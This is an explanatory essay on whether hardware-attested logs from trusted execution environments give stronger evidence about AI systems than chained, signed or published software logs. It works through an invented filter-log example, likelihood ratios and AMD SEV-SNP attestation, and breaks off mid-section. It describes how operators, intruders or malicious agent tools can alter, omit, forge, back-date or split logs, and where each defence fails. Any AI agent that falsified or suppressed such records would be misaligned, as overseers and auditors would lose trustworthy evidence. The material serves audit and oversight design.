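# Hardware-attested logs for AI systems, and whether they are stronger evidence than software logs

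## What a log must prove, and where it can fail

A log is a list of records that a program writes as it works, usually one per event, with the time, the event and the program or user involved. Operators of AI systems, the companies and agencies that run the models and the computers under them, keep logs to find faults, bill customers and answer questions from outsiders. An auditor may ask which model handled a loan application, and a court or an insurer may ask whether a safeguard was working on the day something went wrong.

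Most systems keep software logs, which software under the operator's control writes, stores and, if the log is signed at all, signs. A hardware-attested log comes from code inside a protected area of a processor, and its signature traces back to a secret in the chip. Its advantage is that the operator, who may have a motive to change the record, no longer holds the signing key. How much that adds depends on what the reader wants to conclude from the log.

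### One request, one entry

A customer complains about an answer from a chat assistant. The operator replies that version 4.1 of its model produced the answer, and that a safety filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests, checked the request before the model answered. The operator offers this log entry as proof: request 8841, 3 March, 14:02:07, model 4.1, filter result "pass", answer sent.

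A provider has a commercial reason to misreport which model it ran, because it can sell one model, answer with a cheaper one and keep the difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to commercial models, and traced 17 of them through 187 academic papers. It tested 24 endpoints from three of these services to check whether each provided the model it was sold as, using a fingerprinting method that compares answers to chosen prompts with the answers of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These are grey-market sellers, most of them individuals who give no verifiable identity, so the failure rate can't be applied to established providers. Zhang and colleagues also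 stress that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is behind an endpoint, but not proof.

Occasional substitution is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for swapped models, assumes an endpoint that sends each request to a substitute model with some small probability. This saves the provider money and leaves most answers unchanged. Such a test can show that an endpoint sometimes substitutes another model, but not which model answered request 8841. The operator's published documents can't show that either. A model card, the developer's description of a model's training and intended use, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026). The remaining evidence is a record made when the request was answered.

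### Five claims in one entry

An operator who hands over the entry for request 8841 is asking the reader to accept several things at once:

- The entry is unaltered. The auditor reads exactly what the program wrote on 3 March.
- Nothing is missing. The log holds every event of the kind it is supposed to hold.
- The time is right.
- The stated code produced the entry. Model 4.1 and the filter were running, rather than some other program that prints their names.
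- The content is true. The filter did examine this customer's request, and "pass" means what the reader takes it to mean.

A log can meet any of these requirements and still fail the next. For example, the model version in an ordinary log may be a string that a programmer typed into a settings file months ago, so an unaltered, complete and correctly timed log can still have the wrong model on every line.

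Financial auditors have long distinguished two of these questions: occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) and completeness (whether every event was recorded). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. An auditor tests occurrence by picking a log entry and looking for evidence of the event outside the log. Testing completeness starts with an outside record, such as the customer's own copy of the conversation, and the auditor then looks for the matching log entry.

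Missing log entries can undermine a claim about a single request, as well as a broad claim such as "every request in March went through the filter". Suppose the filter first returned "block", somebody loosened its settings, and the second attempt returned "pass". If the first attempt is missing from the log, the remaining entry is genuine but badly misleading.

Zhao also argues that a claim is checkable only if it specifies in advance the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" can't be checked because it specifies none of these. The operator's claim about request 8841 does better, but it is still weak because the operator wrote every record it rests on.

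### How a software log misleads

| What happens | In the example | Who is in a position to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | "Block" becomes "pass", or the filter check moves from after the answer to before it | The operator; an intruder with administrator rights; an AI agent that can write to the log file |
| Omission | The entry for a failed filter run never appears | The same three, and also plain malfunction |
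| Invention | An entry describes a filter run that never took place | The same three |
| Back-dating | The operator installs the filter on 5 March and the entry carries the date 3 March | Whoever controls the clock or can supply the time stamp |
| Different versions for different readers | The regulator receives a log with the filter run, the customer's lawyer a log without it | Chiefly the operator; an intruder who controls the server that hands out copies |

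An AI agent, the newest item on this list, is a model that acts through tools such as a mail program or a database. The software around it often keeps the only record of what it did. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents log to a simple text file that malicious skills or tools can overwrite. One bad add-on with write access can therefore falsify the log, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

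*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for agent logs, assumes an attacker who takes over the machine at some moment and can then edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different readers. Cryptography can protect entries written before the takeover if a commitment to them has already left the machine or an outside copy exists. It cannot guarantee that anything the machine writes afterwards is true. An operator who wants to cheat has controlled the machine from the start, so there may be no earlier entries for cryptography to protect.

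Inventing a log entry can take little skill. *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002) demonstrates this on a standard Unix machine, where the logging program accepted messages from any user and did not add its own timestamp to messages that already had one. Casey wrote a small program that submitted a fake printer error dated 13 April, which appeared in the system log between two genuine entries from 6 May. The program needed no permission to write to the log file because the logging service did the writing. The odd date gave the forgery away, but a forger who picks a plausible time leaves no such trace.

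Casey also describes a 1995 murder case in which the suspect claimed to have been at work. The alibi depended largely on a time stamp showing when someone had last configured a network device. The device had no clock and took its time from a management computer, which the suspect fully controlled and which held the only log of the change. Investigators believed that the suspect had fabricated the record several days after the killing, but they had failed to seize the computer in their first search, so nobody could show conclusively whether the time was false. The record could not support the alibi, and the court convicted the suspect.

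Log records are often lost without anyone intending it. On a university network in April 2002, a collector of traffic records captured 206,760 of them in one busy quarter of an hour and lost 179,520. A rate-limiting device had been throttling the records on their way to storage, and the people who relied on them didn't know. In a harassment case that Casey describes, a computer failed to record one logout. The remaining login entry made it look as if the main suspect had been connected for more than five days, including the time of one of the acts. Other records pointed to a different person.

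Deliberate omission is worse, because it can survive every check on the log itself. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm hands over an agent's signed log of outgoing emails. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, forming a hash chain, and the whole log verifies. But it lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway, a separate system that every outgoing message must pass through, lists four. Zhao cites an experiment with the same result, *Hearsay* (2026) by Dai and colleagues. A hash chain over the log kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of their recorder, which protects only the events that reach it.

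Whoever keeps a log can give different versions to different readers, which computer scientists call equivocation. A reader who sees only one version can't detect this, because each version may be internally consistent and carry a valid signature from the same key. Readers can detect it only by comparing their copies or by all checking them against the same public value.

### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

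A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file gives an entirely different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Anyone who noted the log's hash on 3 March can therefore check in June whether the log has changed.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes the signature from the contents of a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly those contents. It does not show when they signed or whether the contents are true. If the operator holds the private key, the operator can sign a false entry as easily as a true one, and the signature will protect the false entry against tampering by anyone else.

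Protected hardware is meant to keep that key from the operator. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that isolates running code and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, describes the usual arrangement in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). Data are encrypted in main memory, the processor decrypts them only for the isolated code, and it encrypts the results again on their way out.

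An outsider still has to find out what is running inside the TEE. When a program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. On request, the hardware also produces an attestation report, a signed statement that contains the measurement, details of the processor and its firmware, and a short field that the running program can fill with any data. The signing key stays inside the chip, and the manufacturer certifies it. The outsider first checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the measurement with the expected one. For request 8841, passing both checks would mean that a genuine processor had loaded the expected logging program. It would mean the same for the filter and the model only if the hardware had measured them too.

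ANSSI warns that hardware does not automatically measure all the code that runs in a TEE. A program can load more code after start-up without changing the original measurement. The usual remedy is for each piece of measured code to check the next piece before starting it. ANSSI says customers of current cloud services for protected virtual machines cannot verify that whole sequence, partly because the cloud company supplies the earliest code and often does not release it for review.

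Even a correct and complete measurement is only a number that identifies the software. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind many of these standards, says that a software hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something real, such as an audit or published code. If nobody outside the company has examined the filter, a matching measurement shows only that the operator ran its usual filter, which might let everything through.

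### Who vouches for whom

The vocabulary for these exchanges comes largely from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) sets out a general architecture for remote attestation and names its roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, which in the example is the server with the TEE. The verifier checks this evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party, which might be an auditor, a court, an insurer, or a program that grants access to a network, uses the result to make a decision. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure code and sign evidence correctly. The reference value provider supplies the measurements that count as acceptable.

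One arrangement works like a passport. A citizen gives a birth certificate to the passport agency, which checks it and issues a passport that the citizen shows at an immigration desk. The citizen is the attester, the agency is the verifier, and the desk is the relying party, which never sees the birth certificate. In the other arrangement, modelled on an employer's background check, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The second arrangement has an advantage for a disputed log, because an auditor who holds the original evidence can choose the verifier and have the evidence checked again if a flaw in the hardware is discovered later.

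One organisation may fill several roles. If the operator supplies the reference values for its own filter and also runs the verifier, the auditor receives the operator's statement that its software matches its own expectations. The manufacturer contributes a little by vouching for the chip, but it knows nothing about the filter. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. Attestation gives information about trustworthiness, but someone must still decide whether to trust the system, starting with whether to believe the manufacturer.

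### What "stronger evidence" means

Casey proposed a scale for ranking digital evidence, from C0, for evidence that contradicts known facts, to C6, for evidence that is tamper-proof and beyond question. No digital source had reached C6 in 2002. An ordinary, uncorroborated system log rates C2, "somewhat uncertain". A cryptographically signed entry rates C4, "probable", but drops to C1 at any sign that the signed log has been compromised. The scale is useful, but it rates a record without first defining what that record is supposed to show.

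Forensic scientists use a measure that avoids this. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, prefers the likelihood ratio wherever there are enough data to calculate one:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The numerator is the chance of seeing this record if the claim is true, and the denominator is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. One record is stronger evidence for a claim than another if its ratio is higher.

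The claim that the filter ran on request 8841 can serve as an example, with invented numbers. If the filter ran, the log will contain an entry for it with probability 0.95, since even honest systems lose entries. If the filter did not run, but the operator could easily write the entry anyway, the probability of finding one might be 0.50. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. If the entry also carries a hardware signature that is hard to fake, the probability of a false entry might fall to 0.05, which raises the ratio to 0.95/0.05 = 19. The probability of an entry when the filter ran is still 0.95, so all of the improvement comes from making the entry less likely to exist when the claim is false.

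A reader's odds after seeing a log are the odds held beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A reader who began at even odds ends at 1.9 to 1 with the software log, a probability of about 66%, and at 19 to 1 with the hardware-signed one, or 95%. A more suspicious reader, who began at 10%, ends at about 17% and 68%. A ratio of 19 therefore means a 95% chance that the filter ran only if the reader began at even odds. The Forensic Science Regulator warns experts against confusing the two, an error known as the transposed conditional or the prosecutor's fallacy. On the regulator's verbal scale, a ratio between about 1 and 3 does not help to decide between the two propositions, and one between 10 and 100 makes the observations "more probable" under one of them. The invented ratios put the software log in the lowest band and the hardware log two bands higher, well below the top.

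Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. An operator who faked one software log would presumably fake a second to match, so a second log from the same operator does not raise the ratio from 1.9 to 1.9 × 1.9.

The 0.05 is the debatable figure. A denominator of this sort is sometimes measurable. *API-TAIL* requires its test to accuse honest endpoints at most 10% of the time, which can be checked on endpoints known to be honest. For a signed log, the denominator has to cover every route to the same false entry, including a stolen key, a bug in the protected code, an unmeasured component, and a request swapped before it reached the chip. It also depends on who might be cheating. ANSSI judges that the technology is "not secure enough" to protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks, and notes that hardware vendors exclude physical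 attacks from what they promise to resist. The agency is considering cloud customers whose provider may be the adversary. In a dispute over an AI log, the operator may be the administrator and may also own the building. The 0.05 could therefore be far too low for a determined operator with physical access to the server, even if it might be too high for an outside intruder.

A ratio also applies to one claim, not to the log as a whole. Suppose the claim is that the operator left out no other requests on which the filter failed. If such requests never reached the protected code, the hardware-signed log looks the same whether or not they existed. The numerator and denominator are then equal, so the ratio is 1 however good the signature is. Zhao proves the corresponding logical result: if two possible histories leave identical records and the claim holds in only one of them, no sound rule that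 reads those records can return anything except "undecidable".

The log might also be used to judge whether request 8841 was harmless. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the filter passes 95% of harmless requests and 40% of harmful ones. A genuine "pass" then has a ratio of 0.95/0.40, about 2.4, for the claim that the request was harmless. Only a better filter could raise that ratio, since better hardware would not change it.

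## What software alone can do: chained, signed and published logs

Many AI agents keep their logs in plain text files, which are a weak baseline for comparison with hardware-signed records. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have designed logs that reveal tampering without a special chip. An operator can combine their methods by linking the entries to one another, changing the key after every entry, and giving outsiders copies of the log's hash.

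### Three entries in a chain

Suppose the chat assistant's true log for one minute on 3 March had three entries. The hashes in this example are invented and only four characters long.

| Entry | Content | Hash stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request 8840, filter result "pass", answer sent | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Request 8841, filter result "block", answer sent through a fault | 90c7 |
| 3 | Request 8842, filter crashed, answer sent unchecked | d52e |

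Each hash covers its own entry and the hash before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives the usual rule:

$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $H$ is the hash function, and the double bar joins two inputs end to end.

After the customer complains, the operator changes "block" to "pass" in entry 2. A reader who recomputes that entry's hash gets 7b04 instead of 90c7. The operator can replace the stored hashes too, but then the log no longer ends in d52e, and anyone who noted that value in March will notice. Kao proves that two different logs can't end in the same hash unless somebody has found a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. If the logs are of equal length, we can walk back from the shared final hash to the first step where the inputs differ, and that step is a collision.

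Deleting entry 3 is easier. Entries 1 and 2 are the same as they were just before the filter crashed, so their hashes still check out. Only a reader who knows the hash d52e, or knows that there were three entries, can tell that one is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues found this weakness when they tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain caught edits and deletions at nine positions but not at the last event in the log.

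Even if the final hash is signed, an operator who holds the key can change entry 2, drop entry 3, recompute the chain and sign the result. In the prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording a chained event took about 48 microseconds. At that speed, rebuilding a log of 100,000 entries would take about five seconds. A reader who sees only the new log cannot tell that an older one existed.

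### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder who steals the signing key can also change earlier entries unnoticed. Forward integrity is the property that prevents this, even when the intruder has the current key. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, who worked on the problem in 1997, with the first definition of forward integrity.

Many later systems build on a design by Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. An untrusted machine keeps the log, and a trusted machine elsewhere holds a copy of the first secret key, $A_0$. For each entry the untrusted machine does the following:

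1. It adds the entry to a hash chain, which gives a new chain value $Y_j$.
2. It computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on both the data and a secret key: $Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j)$.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and erases $A_j$.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds only $A_4$. To change entry 2 undetected, the intruder would need $A_2$, and computing $A_2$ from $A_4$ would mean reversing the hash function, which nobody knows how to do. The trusted machine can compute every key from $A_0$ and check every tag. Like the Agent Flight Recorder, the scheme cannot show that entries written after the break-in are genuine.

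Schneier and Kelsey also protect the beginning and end of the log. The untrusted machine must commit $A_0$ to the trusted machine at the start, so that an intruder can't delete the whole file and claim it never existed. When the log closes, the untrusted machine writes a final entry and erases the last key.

Ma and Tsudik found two gaps in the period before the log closes. First, an intruder can delete the most recent entries, and the trusted machine can't detect this without a record of how many there should be. The intruder can't add to the shortened log, because the key for the next position no longer exists, so the logging machine has to appear to have stopped. Second, if a reader has the trusted machine check only the latest tag, an intruder can alter old entries, rebuild the chain and use the current key to put a valid tag on its new end. The old tags no longer match, but nobody finds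 out until someone checks them one by one.

None of this prevents tampering by an operator who kept $A_0$, because the operator can use it to compute $A_1$, $A_2$ and every later key, rewrite any entry and produce the correct tags. No later check of the log can show that the machine erased a key. The scheme assumes that the machine is honest at first and compromised only later. In a cryptography mailing list message quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

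A MAC is also a problem in a dispute because anyone who can check the tag can also make it. An operator accused of forgery could reply that the auditor forged the entry. Jason Holt's later version replaces the MACs with digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key, but the operator could still keep the first private key.

### Nitro: signing inside the operating system

Forward integrity also fails if the logger is too slow. Ordinary Linux logging queues events and writes them out later, so an attacker who gains administrator rights in the meantime can edit the queue. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that signs each event as it happens, inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Nitro monitors 68 types of request that programs make to the kernel, such as opening a file, starting a program or sending data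 over a network.

Nitro keeps one running tag for a sequence of entries. For three entries $M_1$ to $M_3$, where $G$ is the MAC function and each entry has its own key, the tag is

$$T_3 = G(K_1, M_1) \oplus G(K_2, M_2) \oplus G(K_3, M_3)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for a bitwise combination that cancels out when the same value is applied twice. To hide entry 3, an attacker has to remove its contribution from the tag, but computing that contribution requires the key $K_3$, which Nitro has already overwritten. An older system, KennyLoggings, stored its earlier tags in readable form, so an attacker could cut the log short and restore the matching old tag. Nitro stores tags only occasionally and encrypts them. An auditor can use the stored tags to work out how much of a damaged log is still genuine.

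A more basic fault of the older systems was that they lost much of the log under heavy load. In seven stress tests on a virtual machine with 36 processor cores, QuickLog2, the best earlier system of this type, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2%. If the logger had already signed a lost entry, the auditor's recomputed tag will not match, and the overload will look like tampering.

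Much of Nitro's gain in speed came from giving each core its own key and from using small entries, which averaged 24 bytes in one test against 850 for the standard Linux logger. Nitro added less than a tenth as much processor time on average as NoDrop, which shields the log with a memory-protection feature of Intel processors. However, NoDrop is designed to lose nothing, so the two systems make different trade-offs. In trials of two known attacks, repeated 20 times, Nitro reported tampering every time and correctly identified the unmodified entries.

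Nitro's guarantees assume that the auditor generates the first secret and places it in the server's memory, that the attacker has no administrator rights before the attack, and that the server regularly sends its logs to a trusted machine. These assumptions suit a company defending against outside attackers, but an AI operator has administrator rights from the first day and can copy the secret as soon as it arrives. Zhao and colleagues also concede that software can't prevent an attacker from wiping the log. Preventing that requires storage that nobody can overwrite. Nitro records requests to the operating system, so it could show that the filter program started, but not the filter's result for request 8841.

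### When a record exists

A crash can lose log entries, just as overload can. An AI service can answer the customer and write the log entry in the background, or it can wait to answer until the entry is on disk. If it answers first and the power fails before the entry is on disk, the operator has no record of the answer. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) uses a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2 to measure how waiting affects performance.

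The prototype checks each request against a fixed rule, writes the decision to a log and returns a signed receipt. The receipt identifies the request and the record, includes the record's sequence number, and shows whether the record had reached durable storage before the receipt was sent. If a write fails, the system stops instead of skipping a number. After a restart, it discards an unfinished last record, but it will not open a log that has a gap or in which a complete record is corrupted.

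| Mode | Median delay per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check only, no record | 0.94 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, not yet durable | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed record, durable before the reply | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

These figures come from one laptop-class processor, an Apple M4 Pro, with four parallel workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes. Adding workers doesn't increase throughput, because one lock keeps the records in order. With eight workers, throughput stayed near 243 requests per second and the delay doubled to 32 milliseconds. A 16-millisecond delay is hardly noticeable in a chat assistant that takes seconds to answer, and 242 requests per second is about 21 million a day. A larger service would need to keep several logs or write records to disk in groups.

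The paper is unusually frank. An earlier published version of RuntimeGuard-AI described a design based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. That version also reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce. Beshane removed the proof component, which was a dummy, and rebuilt the system around claims that tests could check.

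The receipt matters more to an outsider than the speed. A customer who holds a signed receipt for request 8841 can demand the matching record and will catch an operator who has deleted it. Customers who refuse answers without receipts would force the operator to log something for every request they make. Receipts therefore guard against omitted records without special hardware, but only for events that involve an outsider.

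### Trees, witnesses and split views

The customer still needs a practical way to check that the record is in the log. With a hash chain, that means downloading everything from the record to the end of the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that this download would be 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. Their structure, a form of Merkle tree, reduces the proof to 3 kilobytes.

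A Merkle tree hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and so on up to a single value, the root. With four entries whose hashes are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the root is

$$R_4 = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)\big)$$

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator supplies $a$ and $H(c \,\|\, d)$, which form an inclusion proof. The customer computes $b$ from the entry, hashes it together with $a$, hashes the result with $H(c \,\|\, d)$, and compares the outcome with the published root. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof.

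A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose an auditor holds the root from when the log had three entries, with an empty slot in place of the fourth:

$$R_3 = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, \text{empty})\big)$$

The operator sends $H(a \,\|\, b)$, $c$ and $d$. The auditor computes both $R_3$ and $R_4$ from these. If both match the published roots, the auditor has confirmed that the first three entries are the same in both versions without reading any of them.

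The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, cites the trees of Crosby and Wallach as Certificate Transparency's method. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other machines did the signing. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 also groups its records into signed trees. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking that one record belonged to it took about 4 microseconds.

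Crosby and Wallach assume that nobody ever trusts the party that keeps the log. This assumption is harsher than Schneier and Kelsey's, and closer to a dispute over an AI log. The operator can still maintain two trees, one with the filter crash and one without it, and supply valid proofs from each. To catch this, customers pass every signed root they receive to auditors, who demand consistency proofs between roots from different customers. The operator can't produce such a proof for two conflicting histories, and its signatures on both roots are evidence against it.

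This works only if at least one auditor is honest and auditors examine every root. If the operator knows that nobody will check a root, it can tamper freely with the events that only that root covers. Browser makers and researchers have an interest in watching website certificates, but a company's log of loan decisions may have nobody watching it. Privacy law may also keep the log's entries from the public, although the roots alone reveal very little.

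### Publishing the hash

An operator can also publish its roots where anyone can read them and the operator can't alter them. The Agent Flight Recorder, the design for agent logs by Bindschaedler and colleagues, uses a public blockchain, a shared register that many independent computers maintain. For each agent action, the recorder stores the proposed tool call, the policy check, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It gathers 100 events into a Merkle tree, combines its root with the previous batch's root, and publishes the resulting 32 bytes. The operator keeps the encrypted events and can hand over keys for single events.

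When the researchers created split views by forking a log into two versions, the chain and the trees detected none of the ten forks, but comparison with the published roots detected all of them. The protections added little time or storage. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions there. The dollar figures are based on assumed fees, and most of the tests used artificial events.

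The batch size sets how long the operator can alter logged events before publishing the root. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves a window of 100 seconds. Batches of ten cut that to ten seconds but raise the price on the cheaper network to about $23. The operator could also extend the window by publishing late, so someone has to check that roots are published on schedule.

Anchoring also helps to date entries. A root published on 5 March proves that its entries existed by then, and an entry dated 3 March that first appears under that root needs explaining. The root does not show how long before 5 March an entry was written, since an operator can hold back an old entry and publish it later.

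Chained, signed and published logs do not require a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is justified when the two sides have not agreed on a neutral party, and that a time-stamping service or a shared transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when they have, though they did not test these alternatives. Even with a blockchain, the reader must know beforehand which account belongs to the operator's recorder, or the operator could publish a second history from another account. The operator must also keep the log entries, because without them the published root shows only that a log once existed.

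### False from the start

An operator that uses all of these methods gives up most of its ability to rewrite past entries. In the invented figures for request 8841, the software log's likelihood ratio was only 1.9, because a false entry had a probability of 0.50. If the operator would have forged the entry only after the customer complained in four out of five such cases, prompt anchoring would prevent those forgeries and reduce the probability to 0.10. The ratio would then rise to 9.5 without special hardware, half the 19 assumed for the hardware-signed entry.

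The improvement disappears if software generates the false entries. A program that prints "pass" without calling the filter makes a false entry in microseconds, and the chain, the tree and the blockchain then preserve it. The entry looks the same whether or not the filter ran, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. An outdated model name in a settings file also produces false entries, even if nobody is dishonest.

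Chaining, signing and publishing a log also can't reveal events that never reach it. Customers can insist on receipts for their own requests, but when an agent changes a database or deletes a file, there may be no outsider with a record of it. The scheme from Bindschaedler and colleagues can detect a missing batch, because the link between published roots breaks, but not an event suppressed before its batch closed.

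Finally, a signature shows which key signed a record, but software alone cannot show which program used the key. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 records a hash of the exact policy text, which prevents an honest program from mislabelling the policy it applied. But an operator who replaces the program can write the same hash beside decisions the policy never produced. Beshane therefore lists replaced code among the attacks the system does not resist, along with restoring an older valid copy of the whole log.

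For agent logs, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose moving the gateway, the program that passes on an agent's tool calls, into a TEE. A third party could then compare the gateway's measurement with a published build instead of trusting that the operator left the recorder on. They have not built this version, and they expect that a compromised attestation key and actions that bypass the gateway would remain risks.

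## A hardware-signed log on one server, step by step

AMD's server processors already have the features a protected logger needs. In this example, the chat assistant that answered request 8841 runs on one machine with an AMD EPYC processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the model's arithmetic. The logger, the safety filter and the program that runs the model share a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, running beside others on the same hardware. AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) makes that virtual machine a TEE.

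Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, can read and change anything inside them. Under SEV-SNP the processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The processor also detects attempts to swap pages of memory or put old ones back, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). AMD designed this for customers who trust their own virtual machine but distrust the cloud company that runs it. The operator of an AI system may control both. Encrypted memory keeps the operator's hypervisor out, but it doesn't protect against a back door that the operator built into the logger.

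### From the chip's secret to the attestation key

AMD fuses a secret into each processor at the factory. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, starts before the main cores and derives the attestation key from this secret and the firmware's version numbers. AMD calls this key the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) lists four version numbers used to derive it: those of the secure processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main cores' microcode.

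AMD's earlier design gave each chip one fixed key. An attacker could install old, faulty firmware, extract the key and sign reports in the name of any version, as Shen and Qin recount in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). The VCEK comes from a one-way hash chain instead. For one firmware component, with version numbers from 0 to 255, the chain is

$$s_{255} = \text{chip secret}, \qquad s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

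The key for version 8 comes from $s_8$, the secret hashed 247 times. The key for version 7 comes from $s_7$, the secret hashed 248 times. Version 8 firmware can therefore compute the older key by hashing $s_8$ once more, but version 7 firmware would have to reverse the hash function to get the newer one. The output for one component starts the chain for the next, so the final key depends on every component's version number.

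AMD deliberately allows the downward step so that updated firmware can recover secrets that an older version protected, according to its *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025). The hypervisor can also keep signing reports with the older key for a while after an update, until customers have fetched the new certificates. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* states that the machine can't go back to the previous firmware once the hypervisor commits to an update.

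An auditor therefore sets a minimum version. If a flaw in version 7 exposes its key, any version 7 report may be forged, but an attacker with that key still can't forge a version 8 report. This protection fails if someone steals the chip secret itself, as Shen and Qin did on Milan, the first generation of SEV-SNP processors.

An auditor of logs may not receive a report signed in March until June. If attackers learned in May how to extract the version 7 key, a version 7 report dated March could have been forged in June. Anchoring the report's hash in March rules that out.

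The auditor also needs a reason to believe that a given VCEK belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the VCEK. The root and intermediate certificates last 25 years and the VCEK certificate lasts seven, according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). AMD creates each VCEK certificate when somebody requests it and dates it from the day before. If the chip signs a report in March and the operator fetches the certificate in June, the certificate starts in June. The operator should store a certificate fetched in March with the log, because a certificate's date doesn't show when the chip signed the report.

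Cloud companies may instead sign with a key that AMD derives from a secret it keeps for each company. The auditor can use that key's certificate to confirm that a genuine AMD processor signed the report, but the certificate doesn't identify the chip.

### Measuring the logger

When the operator starts the virtual machine, the secure processor takes in its initial memory page by page and updates a running hash:

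$$d_k = H\big(d_{k-1} \,\|\, H(p_k) \,\|\, m_k\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the page and $m_k$ is its address, type and access rights. The last value is the measurement. Even loading the same pages in a different order changes the measurement.

In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up options, the processor's initial state, and the initial RAM disk, a small file system the kernel unpacks into memory. It does not cover disks the virtual machine opens later, code it downloads, or anything that changes while it runs. The logger and the filter therefore belong in the RAM disk. If they were on an ordinary disk, the operator could replace either one without changing the measurement, unless measured code checked the disk's contents first.

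A large model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are usually too big for a RAM disk, so the measured code can hash the weights file while loading it and write the hash into the log. The log's identifier for "Model 4.1" is then computed from the file the server loaded, instead of being a string somebody typed into a settings file.

An auditor who wants to calculate the expected measurement independently has to build the same software from its source code. Asad and colleagues point out that the build must match byte for byte. A time stamp inside one program, or a library whose version the developers did not fix, is enough to make the measurements differ.

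SEV-SNP also lets a verifier approve software by its signer. Someone signs the software's expected measurement before launch. The secure processor stops the launch if the software does not match, and later reports contain a hash of the signer's key. This is convenient if an independent reviewer signs each release, but an operator who signs the releases can also sign a logger that misreports.

### Binding the log key to a report

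Once it is running, the logger generates a key pair for signing entries. The private half, the log key, stays in encrypted memory. Key attestation then ties the public half to the hardware:

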